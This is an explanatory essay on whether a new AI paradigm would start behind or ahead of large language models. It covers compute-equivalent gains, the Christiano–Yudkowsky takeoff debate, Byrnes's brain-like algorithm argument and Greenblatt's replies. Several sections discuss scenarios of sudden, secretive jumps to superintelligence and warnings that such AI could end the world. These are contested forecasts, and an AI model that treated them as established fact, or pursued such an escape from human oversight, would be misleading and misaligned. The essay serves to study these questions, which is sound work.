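# Would a new AI paradigm start ahead of or behind the one it replaces?

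## What does it mean for a new AI paradigm to start ahead or behind?

An AI paradigm is a family of methods that share a core learning approach. The incumbent paradigm is large language models (LLMs), which are the strongest AI systems of late 2026. LLMs are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and act. A challenger is any other paradigm that might replace them. Researchers disagree about what the first versions of a successful challenger would look like. Some expect them to start out weaker than the LLMs of the day and improve publicly, overtaking LLMs slowly. Others expect a challenger to surpass every existing system before most people have heard of it. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the words "ahead" and "behind", which people use for several different comparisons made at different dates.

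### From hand-built features to reasoning models

Until about 2010, most working systems for recognising images or speech relied on hand-designed features. Engineers decided which properties of the input mattered, such as the edges in a photograph, wrote code to extract them, and passed the results to a fairly simple statistical classifier. Deep learning removed most of that design work. A neural network with many layers takes in raw pixels or text and learns useful features during training. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dates neural networks to the 1950s and networks with several layers to 1967, decades before this change.

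The Transformer, a neural network design from 2017, changed how deep learning handles sequences such as sentences. Its predecessor for text, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes words one after another and keeps a running memory. In a Transformer, each word can draw directly on any earlier word, and chips can process a whole passage in parallel during training. Developers scaled Transformers up into LLMs, and around 2022 they turned LLMs into chatbots by training them on human ratings of their answers. Reasoning models, which followed in 2024, are LLMs that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers improve them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

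No sharp line separates the steps that were new paradigms from those that were refinements. The Astral Codex Ten essay suggests picturing an evolutionary tree, in which any two of today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor and everything else descended from the multi-layer network is a distant cousin. A challenger then differs from the incumbent according to how far back it branched off. The essay gives two well-known LLM sceptics as examples. Yann LeCun thinks that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can, may still use deep learning but will not be an LLM. Gary Marcus expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Reasoning models branched off recently and keep the Transformer and the training on text, so they count as part of the incumbent.

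One measurable test for a new paradigm is whether it changes how fast models improve with more computing power, but this test may be too broad. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares that rate for small LSTMs, early-style Transformers and modern Transformers, each trained at a range of sizes. Transformers improved faster with added computing power than LSTMs did, but the refinements that separate modern Transformers from early ones barely changed the rate. In 2022 developers learned to use more of their computing power for extra text and less for extra model size. By the paper's calculation, the benefit of that correction also grew with scale, though few people would call it a new paradigm.

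### Compute as a yardstick

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is a convenient measure because, within one paradigm, performance improves fairly predictably as training compute increases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute in notable frontier runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the yardstick to compare improvements that otherwise have no common unit. Their procedure is short:

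1. Measure how well a model does when developers train it the old way with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure how well a model does with the same C plus the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would need to reach that better result.

The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the new method improves performance as much as using five times the compute would, which is a little over a year of growth if compute grows 4.5-fold a year. A gain below 1 means that the new method is worse than the old one.

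A single number of this kind hides differences between tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a model on human demonstrations and preferences improved its instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would, but gave no improvement on many other language benchmarks. A new paradigm could easily be just as uneven, far ahead on one kind of task and useless at another.

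The gain also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function, f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with C. For the step from LSTMs to Transformers, they measured a gain of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a better one. At 2017 compute budgets the gain is about 77, though this is an extrapolation, since their largest models had only about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). An improvement whose gain changes with compute is called scale-dependent.

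If f(C) can grow, it can also start below 1. The crossover point is the amount of compute at which the challenger first matches the incumbent's performance, so that f(C) = 1. The term can also mean the date when this happens. Below the crossover, the challenger looks like a bad idea. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones in small experiments but would do better in large ones. A researcher with a small budget would presumably discard such an algorithm.

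Apart from any difference in the core idea, the incumbent has an engineering lead from years of tuning, better data, specialised software and chips that suit the method. Much of that work would not carry over to a method that learns differently.

### Three comparisons under one word

As an invented example, suppose someone discovers a new method that, in its raw form, is five times as compute-efficient as the incumbent was in its raw form. Years of engineering have since made the incumbent 20 times more efficient, while the new method has had no such work. The inventors have 10 units of compute, and the incumbent's developers have 1,000.

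Multiplying compute by efficiency puts both on one scale. Researchers call the product effective compute, which the research group Epoch AI explains as the compute the original method would have needed for the same result.

| Comparison | Incumbent | New method | Position of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute, equal tuning (none on either side) | 10 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 5 times ahead |
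| Equal compute, unequal tuning | 10 × 20 = 200 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 4 times behind |
| Best system each side can field | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 400 times behind |

Nothing about the new method changes from one row to the next. An enthusiast who reports that it beats the incumbent fivefold is right, and so is a customer who tries it and finds it hopeless. To match the incumbent's best system on the strength of its core idea alone, with the inventors' 10 units, it would need a gain of 2,000 where it has 5. With tuning as good as the incumbent's, it would need 200 units of compute, a fifth of what the incumbent uses. (The example holds every multiplier fixed. With a scale-dependent improvement the factor of 5 would itself move as the budget grew.)

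Comparing two methods at equal tuning is the best guide to which will win if both attract money and talent. Comparing the best available systems shows which can do more good or harm today. People who disagree about whether a challenger "starts behind" are often making different comparisons.

Equal tuning is also hard to achieve. Before training, researchers must choose settings such as how large a step the network takes at each update, and a poor choice can make a good method look bad. Gundlach and colleagues concede that this might affect their own result. They found very little earlier work on how LSTMs scale, whereas the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and an exhaustive search for the best settings at every size could narrow the gap. They also cite stochastic gradient descent, an old and simple training procedure that researchers long considered inferior for Transformers,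 until a 2025 experiment with the right settings found only a very small difference. Bias can also favor the new method, because inventors tend to tune their own method much more carefully than the baseline they want to beat. A published comparison between a new method and the incumbent may therefore lie anywhere between the first two rows of the table, and readers will often have trouble telling where.

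### Four dates

"Start" is as ambiguous as "ahead". A new paradigm has at least four dates that someone might call its beginning:

- **Invention:** a researcher describes the core idea or makes a toy version work.
- **First competitive laboratory result:** a system built on the idea matches the incumbent on a task that people care about.
- **Adoption by a leading company:** a developer with frontier-scale compute commits a large share of it to the new method.
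- **Wide use:** ordinary people and businesses rely on it.

Almost any method is behind when it is invented, so the claim that new paradigms start behind is nearly trivial if "start" means the date of invention. The claim is more substantial if "start" means the first competitive result or the moment a leading company adopts the method. The gaps between these dates also matter, because they give outsiders time to notice the new method. The Transformer was invented five years before ChatGPT, its first great commercial success. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* attributes most of that delay to scaling up and predicts that a future paradigm will not be held up in this way, because the large laboratories already have the computing power.

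The dates don't have to come in this order either. A company might keep a strong method secret and adopt it before outsiders see any results. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that the next paradigm will probably far surpass human ability while its developers are still testing it. If that happens, a public that waits for products will have waited too long.

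### How high the bar stands in late 2026

The incumbent is strongest where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by METR's November update this length had reached about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's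 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although newer models are "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

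How hard it is for a new paradigm to show that it is better depends a good deal on the task. On a benchmark where LLMs already score 98%, a challenger has almost no room to improve on the score and could at most match it with less compute. There is far more room for improvement in choosing a research direction or running a long, ill-defined project. A challenger could clearly lead at such work while still losing to LLMs at mathematics and code.

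### The two positions

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than humans at almost all intellectual work. If LLMs reach superintelligence on their own, a new paradigm's strength relative to them matters much less. Otherwise, the speed and visibility of takeoff depend on whether the new paradigm starts ahead of LLMs or behind them.

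The first position is that early versions of a new paradigm will be worse than the mature systems around them and will need time, money and engineering to catch up. On this view, the world will see the new paradigm coming, because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself and so tends to come first, as Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018).

On the second position, a sufficiently better algorithm would need so little compute and refinement that it could surpass every existing system almost as soon as it did anything impressive. Byrnes, who holds this view, thinks the new paradigm would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years.

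Both camps expect a new paradigm to spend a long time behind the old one. Byrnes thinks most of the work goes into making the new paradigm relevant at all, and that LLMs will be far more useful during that time. The camps disagree about how long the new paradigm will then take to go from its first competitive result to overtaking LLMs. Christiano's argument implies a long period with many visible, moderately good systems, while Byrnes thinks it may be as short as a single training run.

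## Why expect a new method to start behind?

The usual reason for expecting a new paradigm to start behind is Christiano's general claim that a slightly worse version of a thing tends to come first. In 2018 he applied this to AGI, adding that AI slightly short of incredible intelligence would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as under incredibly intelligent AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, says Christiano took over the position from the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AIs would start out as uploaded human brains.

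Applied to a new AI paradigm, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before anyone can build a version of the new method that beats LLMs, someone can build a version that falls a little short of them.
2. The weaker version is already useful, or at least makes it clear that a better one would be.
3. Companies and investors notice, and start to spend money on it.
4. The method therefore reaches the level of LLMs as a well-known and well-funded technology, and outsiders can see it coming.

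Whether a new method starts behind depends largely on how early it gets funding. Christiano's essay is about AGI in general, so the slightly worse system that precedes AGI could be an LLM even if AGI itself uses a method that nobody has tried at scale. The best available AI would then improve smoothly even though the new method appeared suddenly. Christiano addressed this gap in an online debate about the essay with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano conceded that a newcomer with a faster rate of progress can produce giant wins. But he expected that people usually adopt the newcomer while it is still slightly worse than its predecessor, rather than waiting until it is a big leap forward.

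Christiano's reason is that early versions would be profitable. If a company can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world, he argues, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform the world. That developer would then have made "absurd profits" for six months.

### Slightly above or slightly below

In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, one commenter on the debate divided progress into "qualitatively new ideas" and incremental improvements to existing technology. New ideas are much harder to predict, but turning one into a working system takes a lot of detailed work. The commenter therefore guessed that the first version of a new idea is often only slightly better than the state of the art. A graph of the best performance over time would get steeper at that point without jumping.

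Christiano thought that the first version of a new technology is usually worse than what already exists and takes work to bring up to the same level. In small fields, he thought, nobody pays attention to it until it overtakes the old technology. In big fields, people usually start to invest well before then, and they invest a significant fraction of what the old technology receives. He gave solar power, fusion, digital computers, deep learning, self-driving cars and early automobiles as examples.

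Neither of them expected a sudden jump, but their disagreement affects how much warning the world gets. If the first working version is already slightly ahead, outsiders learn that the method exists and that it is better than the old one at the same time. They get more warning if it spends years behind, because they can track the progress of both methods and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

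The commenter also pointed out that a new method can overtake the old one at different dates for different purposes. It may beat the state of the art in a laboratory long before it makes a better product, because a product needs a user interface and has to work with other software. A dangerous AI may need neither, so the period before the method succeeds in the market does not necessarily give people warning of the danger.

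### Why a change of method looks like a bend

People mostly use the best system available, so they see only the performance of whichever method is ahead. Suppose the current method's performance doubles every year on some invented scale, while a new one starts at a tenth of the current method's level and quadruples every year.

| Year | Incumbent | Challenger | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
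| 1 | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 160 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 640 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 10,240 | 10,240 |

The crossover comes about a third of the way through the fourth year. The best available performance doubles each year before it and quadruples each year after it, with no jump in between. A user who looks only at the last column would see progress speed up and might never learn that the challenger had three weak years. In the debate, Christiano described a similar pattern when AI's contribution overtakes that of humans. In that case the two outputs are added together, and the total grows faster as the faster-growing part makes up more of it.

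The same arithmetic gives the length of the warning. If people notice the challenger when it is behind by a factor of G, and it gains on the incumbent by a factor of r each year, the crossover comes log G / log r years later. In the table r is 2, so people who notice the challenger at a quarter of the incumbent's level have two years. If a rich company moves the method from a small budget to its largest data center, r could be 100 for a while, and they would have less than four months.

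This selection effect explains why ordinary changes of method look mild, but it doesn't rule out an exception. The last column is smooth only because the other two are. If the challenger went from 40 to 40,000 in a single training run, the best available performance would jump as well.

### Progress that resumes where it stopped

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bases his version of the argument on how AI companies behave. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that the leading companies don't need a new paradigm, and won't risk pursuing one, as long as LLMs turn more compute into better results. If scaling stalls, he says, they will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have until something works. Progress will then continue from where it left off, at the same rate.

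Alexander also doubts that a suitable idea would take long to arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The Transformer is nine years old, so by this rule the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years. The chance that the wait ends within t years is t / (T + t), which reaches 25% when t is a third of T. That gives a one-in-four chance of an advance as big as the Transformer within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within about five. He thinks the real wait will be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast.

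Alexander and Christiano both expect the best available AI to improve without a jump, but they disagree about when a new method will attract heavy investment. Christiano expects investors to back it well before it overtakes the old one. In Alexander's account, companies leave it unused until they need it, then give it an enormous amount of compute within months. It still starts behind, but outsiders have little time to see it catch up.

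There is some precedent for Alexander's claim that the rate will stay the same. Another participant in the 2021 exchange had the impression that new ideas surprisingly often keep an existing exponential trend going, and gave the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The chip designer Jim Keller has described Moore's law as a series of S-curves, in which each technique works for a range of sizes until engineers have to replace it. New AI methods don't always preserve the rate, though. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the step from LSTMs to Transformers changed how fast performance improved with compute. The claim that progress would resume exactly where it stopped is also a guess. Companies that could no longer make progress with the old method would choose the best proposal they could find, which might be much better than they needed.

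### The nuclear pile and the Wright brothers

Yudkowsky accepts that precursors nearly always exist, but objects that they may not matter. The first nuclear reactor was a pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago, and an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, it could almost sustain one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. A historian can point to a slightly worse version of each invention, but neither did nearly as much of what people wanted.

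Reactor physics shows how a small change in a design can have a huge effect. Each neutron in a reactor produces k new neutrons on average. Over 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size if k is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks that self-improving AI has a threshold like the one at k = 1, and that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or an hour, before AI that is great at it.

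Christiano answered that AI should overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, long before it can double its abilities in seconds. If a system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one would already have done so in a month. This is a good reply if AI gets better at research gradually, but not if that ability depends on an ingredient that older systems lack altogether. Even with the pile, the physicists who built it could measure k rising towards 1, so they had a warning that the public did not.

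Christiano, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discussed the Wright brothers again later in September 2021. Cotra explained that Christiano considers the first flight a new event, but a small one with a poor machine. Aircraft changed the travel industry only after decades of investment. Christiano expects smooth progress in things that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of traveling a mile. He doesn't expect it in height flown, which almost nobody was trying to improve before 1903.

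According to Cotra, Christiano also thinks that AI has already had its first flight, perhaps with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. That view is reasonable if the AI that matters will descend from today's deep learning, but a paradigm that branched off earlier might not have had its first flight yet. Rob Bensinger, who also took part, argued that the quality of the first machine depends on the technology's physical properties, and that the history of ships and bridges gives very little evidence about it. Carl Shulman replied that history does give evidence about ideas in general. Thousands or millions of people have contributed to technology, including computer science, and their discoveries have rarely come in huge lumps. He said an unprecedented leap in algorithms just as AI began to accelerate its own development would be a "separate, additional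 miracle". His point is weaker if the leap causes the acceleration, as Yudkowsky believes, because the leap would then explain why the two coincide.

### Secret projects, small fields and useless prototypes

A new method can start behind and improve steadily without outsiders noticing. Christiano acknowledged that a private project might put in 20 person-years before announcing anything, so its progress would look steady to its members but sudden to everyone else. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer as the field grew. He and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in 2021. Yudkowsky said it had appeared suddenly at a high level. Christiano expected its usefulness to rise smoothly, though in steps whose size depended on arbitrary decisions about when to release a new version.

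Small fields are a bigger exception, and Christiano openly allows for them. He explained the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, partly by a large laboratory having entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the standard. He did not expect anyone to repeat this in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research. But it isn't obvious what counts as the field. AI as a whole is one of the most crowded research areas in the world, while a particular alternative to LLMs may have a few dozen people working on it. One of the 2021 commenters made the same point about aviation, saying that flight in general was somewhat crowded in 1903, if one counts balloons and airships, but that few people were working on heavier-than-air machines. In Yudkowsky's scenario, trillions of dollars likewise go into AI, but somebody spends a billion on an odd method at the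 edge of the field before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it.

Christiano could reply that investors look for neglected methods because the rewards are large. That seems right for methods that show some promise, but less convincing for a method that gives no sign of working until several parts are in place. Yudkowsky's example was an AI system that starts to work only after somebody tells its developers about one technical trick, such as batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a deep network at a manageable size. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but not to the best projects in a field, which have already found the easy improvements. The few people working on a new method would not have searched as thoroughly for such improvements.

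Human evolution is the hardest case for Christiano. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans and almost none of the technological ability. Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers do select for it and so will find useful intermediate systems that evolution had no reason to produce. Yudkowsky thought the example was still evidence about the space of possible minds, because a fairly small change to a brain shaped by chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced one that could also build nuclear reactors. Christiano's explanation seems sound for evolution, but it doesn't establish that every method has useful intermediate versions for developers to find.

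However, a weak version can attract money before it is useful if it improves measurably. LLM developers routinely train small models to predict how large ones will perform, and a challenger whose small models improved quickly with scale could win over investors while its products were still worthless. A method that is useless at small scale and shows no sign of improving would be harder to fund.

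### Predictions that test the argument

Christiano made his view easier to test in the later debate by saying that within a few years he would be very surprised if a clever innovation helped as much as a fourfold increase in compute. He already knew of one large exception, the Transformer. By his reading of the original paper, it reduced the compute needed for English–German translation by a factor of about 100 and for English–French by about 10. He counted this as evidence against his view and said he would have expected a smaller gain. He still predicted that such gains would shrink as the field grew, and that teams of 10 or 20 people would not get hundredfold speedups as AI came close to transforming the world.

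Christiano and colleagues also discussed the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove it before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky expected AI to end the world before any such growth. He put the chance of a proof before the world ended at about 40% if that happened within five years, and 65% if it took much longer. Given those estimates, a proof before such growth would be weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, favoring it by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. Yudkowsky also warned that existing techniques might solve the problem while still being large algorithmic advances away from AGI. In that case, a proof would be little evidence about how a new paradigm would begin.

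### Gradual progress can be fast

A new paradigm that starts behind may still be unsafe. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% to 4% he gave as the current rate in 2021. In the exchange with commenters, he put the chance of a faster takeoff, which would give less warning, at about 30%.

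*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He predicted that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

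Faster AI research would also shorten the warning before a new method overtakes the old one. If AI doubled the speed of all AI research, a method two years from overtaking would do so in one. Christiano himself described a gradual process in which AI's abilities double in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings together would take less than two years.

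## Why might a better algorithm leapfrog everything at once?

Byrnes agrees with Christiano that a new paradigm will start behind, but he expects very little time to pass between its first impressive results and superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he bases this view on a guess about the kind of algorithm the human brain runs, whereas many others who expect a fast takeoff base theirs on AI improving itself.

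### The cortex as proof that a better algorithm exists

Byrnes's example of what AGI could do is writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He thinks LLMs will never manage this, and that their developers are making up for a missing ingredient with huge amounts of compute and engineering. Byrnes doesn't defend this premise in the essay, and a reader who expects LLMs to reach superintelligence can reject the rest of the argument here.

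By early 2026 Byrnes had changed his wording but kept the premise. In an interview, he admitted that he would probably have underestimated LLMs if he had been forced to guess. He had also stopped predicting that they would plateau, because a chess program can keep improving at chess without ever becoming good at business. But he still thought LLMs would never match people at inventing concepts and building further concepts on them. He imagined sealing millions of LLMs in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human data. Humans in a similar position invented science and the modern economy, and he doubted that the LLMs would do anything comparable.

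Byrnes's evidence that a better algorithm exists is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. By his account, it is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of different neurons. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers do, but the theories contradict each other and have produced only toy simulations. With a correct and complete theory, a programmer could write software that sees, talks and founds companies. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

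Byrnes also thinks this algorithm is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small. Like Yudkowsky, he points to how little evolution changed the brain after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Anyone with a normal brain can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone first doing a research project on robot control. He expects a single AI design to be just as general.

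The cortex shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that it differs much from what developers already have. One commenter on the essay cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter added that several rival designs match the Transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests they share a bottleneck. Another commenter, who has modeled the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain), thought the cortex and the Transformer do roughly the same job of predicting the world. On that view, LLMs lack an equivalent of the deeper structures, and AGI will be an LLM with some additions, so it would start with everything LLMs can do.

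Byrnes told a third commenter that the cortex is the important part and that LLM researchers already know about the other useful parts. This seems hard to settle today, because nobody knows how the cortex works. Byrnes uses that ignorance as part of his case, but it also limits how confident he can be that the cortex does something very different from a Transformer.

### Training on a gaming GPU

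Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU, a graphics chip for home computers, could train an AGI from scratch and run it at human speed. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of that period, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would need about 2×10²² FLOP. He bases this guess on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-center chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

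Cheap training would remove one of the main reasons to expect a warning. In Christiano's account, developers need investors, and investors want to see results. A group that needs only ten chips doesn't have to show investors anything. Byrnes adds that an engineer who could turn a weak early version into a product would do better to spend the time improving it, so he doubts that the developers will sell the early versions or even use them much internally.

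### Why the method would look useless for so long

Byrnes thinks LLMs get most of their ability from imitation learning, which means learning to reproduce recorded behavior, in this case human text. This helps them become capable quickly, because a model trained on people's solutions to a problem can often solve similar ones. He thinks it also limits them to roughly the level of existing human knowledge.

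Reasoning models learn by reinforcement too, but in the interview Byrnes argued that this adds only a little to what they learn from text. He mentioned a paper in which LLMs without such training could usually find the same answers given a thousand attempts. Picking the right attempt out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. By the same measure, he said, ordinary training on text supplies hundreds or thousands of bits. But this comparison may understate what reinforcement does for long tasks. If it makes each of ten steps a thousand times more likely to succeed, the whole task becomes 10³⁰ times more likely to succeed.

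A brain-like method would lack the quick start that LLMs get from imitating human text. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means, whereas an LLM in training becomes more likely to produce Bob's words in the same context. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with sign language, but an LLM that had never seen grammatical text would not. Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He says it took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far beyond that.

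LLMs also make it harder for a new method to get attention or money until it does something they can't. Byrnes's examples are helping with AI research and opening up a huge commercial opportunity. Until then, he expects the method to be like probabilistic programming today, which is a way of writing statistical models as computer programs. It has a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters, but most people ignore it. To get past that stage, a brain-like AI would have to use language and do intellectual work that is beyond LLMs. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from getting that far.

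But researchers might notice the individual discoveries along the way, especially if these improved LLMs. When the host of the interview compared LLMs to airplanes and the next paradigm to rockets, Byrnes answered that a heat tile is a real advance towards a spacecraft but doesn't help anyone build a better airplane. In the same way, a researcher could discover an essential part of the new paradigm, find that it does nothing for LLMs, and see everyone dismiss it.

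### From impressive to superhuman

Byrnes expects that once the method does anything impressive, superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research. Thirty person-years is two years of work for 15 people. Byrnes says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, implies millions of person-years for the same gap. In the shortest case, the system would become impressive and then superintelligent within about a week, during a single training run, because it would keep learning after it became impressive.

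Byrnes sees no reason for progress to stop at human level. A computer could run a brain-like algorithm with more neurons and at a higher speed, and developers could make copies that share what they learn. He imagines a million fast, telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. They wouldn't know everything from the start. If their training hadn't covered cryptocurrency, they might need a day to read about it and experiment with the code, but they would then understand it better than any human expert.

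These copies could improve their own algorithms, but Byrnes thinks this would shorten the process only slightly, because an AI that good at research would already be good at everything else. Yudkowsky puts more weight on self-improvement. Byrnes also allows that a group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could slow down to run tests, but he expects that to add months at best.

The next paradigm could be years away even if it advances quickly once people notice it. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that it was probably 5 to 25 years away. In the 2026 interview he still expected it to go from almost unknown to radical superintelligence within a year or two.

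### Would weaker versions come first?

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks most of Christiano's argument that slightly worse versions come first applies to any paradigm, including a brain-like one. He argues that even if the core idea is simple, people may need a long time to make it work well. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research.

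Greenblatt also expects early versions to waste compute. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Byrnes's figures make this plausible. A version 1,000 times less efficient than the one he describes would need 2×10²⁵ FLOP, the same as GPT-4. That would cost roughly $13 million at the price Greenblatt gives for 2025, about $200,000 for 3×10²³ FLOP. If researchers then tripled the method's efficiency every year, getting it down to one gaming GPU would take more than six years, or three years if they improved it tenfold every year.

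Byrnes expects researchers to make these efficiency gains early, while the method still looks irrelevant. He says nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of work could make it much faster. This argument is most convincing for researchers with little money, who have to make the method efficient before they can get results from it. A large AI company could run the inefficient version immediately. So whether the world sees a weak version may depend on who is working on the method, and on whether anyone with a large cluster has a reason to try it while it looks irrelevant.

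Greenblatt also suggests mixing the new method with imitation learning or with LLMs. Humans don't learn from nearly as much text as LLMs do, but a modified brain algorithm might benefit from 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation on the best human data. Developers would then get useful results from an earlier, weaker version of the algorithm. Byrnes thinks the mixture would do more harm than good. If someone installed a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat Bob's words automatically, she would probably learn less. Predicting what Bob would say helps her, but brains already do that without turning the prediction into speech.

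His fallback is that a mixture no better than an LLM doesn't count against him, because his claim covers only the time after the new method does impressive things that LLMs can't. This is consistent, but it narrows the claim. A mixture that only equaled LLMs could still attract investors and show outsiders that a new kind of AI was on the way. Greenblatt answered that developers need only find some way to use human data, even if that means modifying the brain's algorithm. Alice's example does little to show that developers would fail.

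They also disagreed about games. Greenblatt noted that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. Byrnes offered an imperfect analogy in which LLMs are like the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm is like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that in this case LLMs would first automate a substantial part of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best humans over a year or two with vast computing resources, which he considered very different from a small group doing it in a basement.

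Greenblatt still gave about a 10% chance that AI would leap by at least two years' worth of normal progress before it could fully automate AI research. He put the chance of such a leap at any point before extreme superintelligence at about 20%, and said that people in AI safety tend to underrate the possibility. He gave only about 3% to a narrower scenario, in which a team with fewer than 32 top data-center chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any richer group has built powerful AI. Byrnes's scenario allows up to two years, so the 3% isn't a direct estimate of its likelihood. But the gap between 3% and 10% suggests that Greenblatt expects most sudden jumps to need more chips or more time.

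### What could hold the method back?

Another commenter supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Evolution works by local search, making small changes and keeping the ones that help. If it built the brain's algorithm from many innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared, so an engineer who had only some of them should have something that works to some extent. The commenter allowed that the algorithm might instead be so simple that evolution found it in about one step, or that one innovation might provide most of the benefit.

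Byrnes agreed that a partial brain algorithm would work worse than a complete one, but denied that this affects his claim. He argued that what helps an animal survive may be worthless to someone who already has an LLM. The commenter then imagined that the brain uses 20 innovations, each hard to discover. A few might be enough for an impressive AI, but it could be extremely expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled human, and finding the rest would take much more work.

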